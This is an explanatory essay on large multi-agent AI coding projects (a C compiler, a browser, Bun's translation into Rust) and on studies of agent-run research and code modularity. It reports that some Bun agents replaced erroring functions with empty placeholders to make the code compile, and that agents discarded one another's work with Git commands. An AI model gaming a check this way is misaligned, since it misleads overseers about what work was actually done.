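In February, Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini had a team of Claude instances write a C compiler, which translates C code into instructions for a processor. He describes the project in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, had agents build a web browser, as its engineer Wilson Lin explains in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*. Sumner (2026) used Claude to translate Bun, which runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser, from the programming language Zig into Rust, as he reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*.

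| Project | Code written | Agents at peak | Time | Cost of model use | Human role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler | 100,000 lines | 16 | 2 weeks | Just under $20,000 | Built the scaffold and the tests |
| Web browser | Over 1 million lines | About 2,000 | About 1 week | Not published | Wrote the instructions, then left the agents alone |
| Bun | About 780,000 lines | About 64 | 11 days | About $165,000 | Planned the translation, watched the agents and changed their instructions |

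Lin gave the peak number of browser agents in an interview with the programmer Simon Willison, *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026). The other figures come from the developers' own accounts. Anthropic has owned Bun since December 2025, so it had an interest in the success of both the compiler and the translation.

### Dividing the work

Carlini's agents had no manager. Each one worked on its own copy of the code, and they coordinated through Git, version-control software that records every change and merges changes from different people:

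1. An agent claims a task by adding a small text file with the task's name. If two agents claim the same task, Git forces the second to choose another.
2. The agent does the work, merges in the other agents' changes, uploads the result and deletes the file.
3. The scaffold starts a new session with an empty context, which reads the project's notes and picks the next task.

The agents used the code and notes as shared memory, so none of them needed to know the project's whole history. The work continued this way through nearly 2,000 sessions.

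In Cursor's first system, equal agents also claimed tasks, but through one shared file with a lock. Some agents held the lock too long or forgot to release it, and 20 agents did only as much work as two or three. When Cursor replaced the locks with a simpler method, the agents made small, safe changes and avoided the hard problems. The company then gave the agents separate roles. Planners studied the code and created tasks, each worker finished one task without contacting the others, and a judge decided after every cycle whether to continue. Lin told Willison that most changes did not conflict, because the planners gave the workers tasks with little overlap.

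Sumner had trouble coordinating his agents too. Two minutes into the full translation, they were running Git commands that hid or discarded one another's unfinished work. He had Claude add a rule against such commands to the instructions and then restarted the agents.

Dividing up a program depends on its interfaces, the agreed ways one part uses another. One agent can rewrite a browser's font code while another rewrites its network code, provided that neither changes the interfaces the rest of the program uses. Bun already had interfaces, and Sumner kept the old program's structure, so an agent could translate one of its 1,448 files using a guide, without reading all the others.

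### Finding and repairing mistakes

The first complete draft of Bun in Rust did not work. After the agents resolved the program's circular dependencies, the Rust compiler reported about 16,000 errors, or one for every 33 lines of the original. Under the formula for accumulating errors, a process that never repaired its errors would have had almost no chance of finishing.

The agents repaired the draft in rounds. For each part of the program, one agent fixed the errors, two others looked for faults in its changes, and a fourth applied their corrections. The reviewers saw only the changed code, so that the first agent's reasoning would not influence them. When the program compiled, the agents moved on to Bun's test suite. Bun's developers had written these tests in TypeScript, so the same tests worked for both the Zig and Rust versions. A full run on Linux made about 1.4 million checks. Two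 days after the first full run, the number of test files with failures had fallen from 972 to 23. Sumner adopted the new version once every test passed on all six platforms.

The agents also satisfied some instructions without doing the work. When Sumner told them to get the program to compile, some replaced the functions that had errors with empty placeholders. In response, he changed the instructions and told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification. He generally preferred correcting the process to correcting the code by hand.

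Carlini put most of his effort into tests, because agents without nearly perfect tests would solve the wrong problem. While hundreds of separate tests were failing, each agent could work on a different one. But compiling the Linux kernel was a single huge task, so all 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes.

He solved this with GCC, an established compiler. A test program compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the new compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the new compiler had handled its files correctly. If it didn't, the test program compiled some of those files with GCC instead and tried again, which narrowed down the location of the fault. The agents could then fix different bugs in different files. The method works because files from the two compilers can be combined in one kernel and because GCC's results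 are reliable.

### What the tests missed

The compiler passes 99 percent of most compiler test suites and can build Linux for three types of processor. It still relies on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, because its own code for that stage takes up over 60 kilobytes and the limit is 32. The programs it produces run less efficiently than GCC's, even with GCC's optimisations turned off. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems, but new features and repairs often broke things that had worked. He concluded that the compiler had nearly reached the limits of the model, Claude Opus 4.6. This ceiling had risen since the previous model, Opus 4.5, which could build a compiler that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real project.

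Bun's tests were more thorough, yet the translation introduced 19 known faults, which the developers have since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. For example, one line checked the result of an operation that always ran in Zig, but the Rust version skipped both the check and the operation in the copies that users receive. The translation also fixed 128 old bugs. Claude Code has used the Rust version since June, and Willison (2026) confirmed this independently by finding the names of 563 Rust files in the installed program.

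Outsiders disputed whether Cursor's browser worked at all. *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (embedding-shapes, 2026), a critique by a pseudonymous blogger, reported that none of the latest 100 versions compiled cleanly. Cursor's chief executive had written only that the browser "kind of works", according to *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026). A week after the critique, Lin showed Willison a version that displayed Wikipedia and CNN. It was slow, and an agent had switched off JavaScript.

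One reason is that Cursor allowed temporary errors. Lin argued that if every change had to compile perfectly, thousands of agents would spend their time waiting for one another. He said the rate of errors stayed stable and that agents soon fixed them. The agents had the official web standards and could compare screenshots with reference images, but unlike Bun's agents they didn't have to pass a complete test suite before anyone accepted the result. They also used existing libraries for some tasks, including part of the page layout, because Lin's instructions hadn't said which parts to write from scratch. The project is therefore much weaker evidence of a finished product than Bun is.

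An AI-built copy of an existing program may lack some of the original's tests. *Let’s talk about LLMs*, a sceptical essay on AI programming, discusses how Cloudflare used AI to rebuild Next.js, a framework for building websites. The developers chose which features to support and copied the tests for those features. They left out a test for a request-handling component that lacks a required part, because other tests seemed to cover that component. The released version had security problems, although AI agents had reviewed the code.

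### Work without a ready-made test

The same essay relies on an argument by the computer scientist Fred Brooks, who held that the hard part of building software is specifying, designing and testing the underlying ideas, rather than writing the code. Writing the code instantly can't make the whole project ten times faster unless coding takes up more than nine tenths of the effort.

Sumner estimates that the translation would have taken three engineers about a year. One engineer finished it in 11 days, roughly a hundredth of the working time. The old program already defined nearly everything the new one should do, so almost all the remaining work was writing and checking code. This makes the result weaker evidence against Brooks than it seems. Willison (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, reports that Chris Lattner, who created the compiler software LLVM, reached a related conclusion after reading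 the code of Carlini's compiler. Lattner was generally impressed but thought that design matters more once AI automates the writing of code.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on work that required deciding what to do. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One concerned the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is receiving an unfamiliar kind of data. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model use, extra computers for experiments and web access, and it could delegate work to other agents. The original researchers then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

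The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the scaffold, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Before the test, 9 of the 11 colleagues who answered the question expected the agents to get stuck on errors.

The original authors rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. They thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and much like their own early approaches. But the agents abandoned these ideas after small, weak experiments. On the question about tables, the agent tried six approaches, rejected them all within 14 hours and then wrote a paper arguing that no such approach would work. One of the original authors called this inference "a huge leap". On the question about personas, the agent had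 planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

An AI reviewer gave the agents feedback on each draft. It never recommended acceptance, and it noticed many of the flaws that the human reviewers later criticised. The agents responded mainly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and neither started again with a new approach. Such feedback is harder to use than a failed software test, which usually points to something specific to repair. The AI reviews listed the decisive flaws among many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight.

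These agents had tools, notes, outside feedback and help from other agents, so the additions that the modular side recommends were not enough. Some failures involved memory. Both papers exceeded the page limit, for example, and Kirgis and colleagues partly blame compaction for the agents' failure to follow their instructions. But both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, so a lack of tokens was not the problem. In a repeat of one project, GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex scaffold made most of the same mistakes. But it used up its budget in just over two days, leaving little for testing its best idea on a larger scale.

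The study covers only two questions, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. The reviewers had already answered the same questions in their own way, over months of research, while the agents had six days. Several members of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control, and they disclose this as a possible bias. The results are good evidence that the models tested have a ceiling, but little evidence of whether there is a ceiling in principle.

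There is little evidence from large projects outside software. Kirgis and colleagues mention similar work in the natural sciences by Ahmed and colleagues, who had AI systems write research papers and asked experts to compare them with published ones. Many other projects would lack the fast tests that helped with Bun and the compiler. An agent can test a program thousands of times a day, but with a drug trial or a building, it takes months or years to find out whether a plan worked.

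### Whether the parts stay separate

A program can pass its tests and still be hard to change. Kravchuk-Kirilyuk, Graciolli and Amin (2025), in *The Modular Imperative*, examined whether AI systems write code in separate parts, so that a programmer can change one without understanding all the others. They asked Claude Sonnet 4 to build a mock control page for a blog, and it wrote a single 586-line file. When they also specified the parts and their interfaces, the model wrote separate files, but with four times as much code and no added functionality. Some parts still depended on each other in hidden ways.

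They then asked for changes to a to-do list program of about 100 lines, running each experiment twice. In one run, the model changed all four files for a request that concerned a single part. In another, it wrote a clean new part that read another part's private data instead of using that part's public interface. This works only until somebody changes how the private data is stored. On one task, the instruction "Respect modularity" helped only slightly, but adding an instruction to implement only what the user had explicitly requested produced a clean change.

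These programs are tiny and the model is old. One of the researchers works for the company that makes Rubric, the specification tool that did well in the tests. But Carlini saw related problems in a much larger program. His agents often rewrote functions that already existed, so he assigned one agent to remove the duplicates. He judged the code reasonable but far below what an expert would write. Ignoring interfaces matters more as a project grows, because each hidden dependency is another way for a later change to break something.

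Bun partly avoided this problem by copying the structure its developers had designed. Sumner says the new code feels very similar to the old, so the team can still work with it. He had wanted to split the program into about 100 separately compiled parts, which is where the circular dependencies caused the most trouble. It is too early to know how easy any of these programs will be to maintain over several years.

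### Whether one process could have done it

These projects show that systems with tools can build large programs, at least when tests and interfaces exist. They don't show that a single inference process can't, because there seems to be no controlled experiment in which one process attempted the same project. In the nearest comparison, the blogger who criticised Cursor spent three days directing a single Codex agent, which wrote a 20,000-line browser that displays ordinary web pages. Willison (2026) tried the browser and called it "really impressive" in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*. It was much less ambitious than Cursor's browser, and its agent had tools and a person to guide it, but it shows that a basic browser doesn't need thousands of agents.

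Cursor's experience with single agents is less clear. Lin told Willison that single agents had made good progress on the browser before he tried using several at once. But Plushcap's *Towards self-driving codebases*, which summarises a later post by Cursor, reports that a single agent became overwhelmed and failed.

The size of the programs gives a rough idea of how much context a single process would need. At about ten tokens per line, the small browser takes up 200,000 tokens and fits easily into a million-token context window. The C compiler would fill the whole window, leaving no room for mistakes or corrections. Bun wouldn't fit, because the old program takes up about 5.4 million tokens and the new one another 7.8 million.

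The agents also generated far more text than the finished programs contain. Carlini's agents generated 140 million tokens, about 140 for every token of the finished compiler, and Sumner's generated 690 million. A more careful model would need fewer drafts and therefore fewer tokens. But a single process that needed as many tokens, running at an assumed 100 tokens per second, would take about 16 days to write the compiler and 80 days to translate Bun.

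A single process also couldn't run the tests, and it might not be able to work out all the results in writing, because some of Bun's tests depend on how particular operating systems behave. A model that made no mistakes wouldn't need the tests. For current models, which made thousands of mistakes in the first draft of Bun, access to a compiler and a test suite probably matters more than the number of agents. One agent with these tools and some way of managing its memory could in principle make the same repairs one after another, though more slowly than the 64 agents that worked on Bun.
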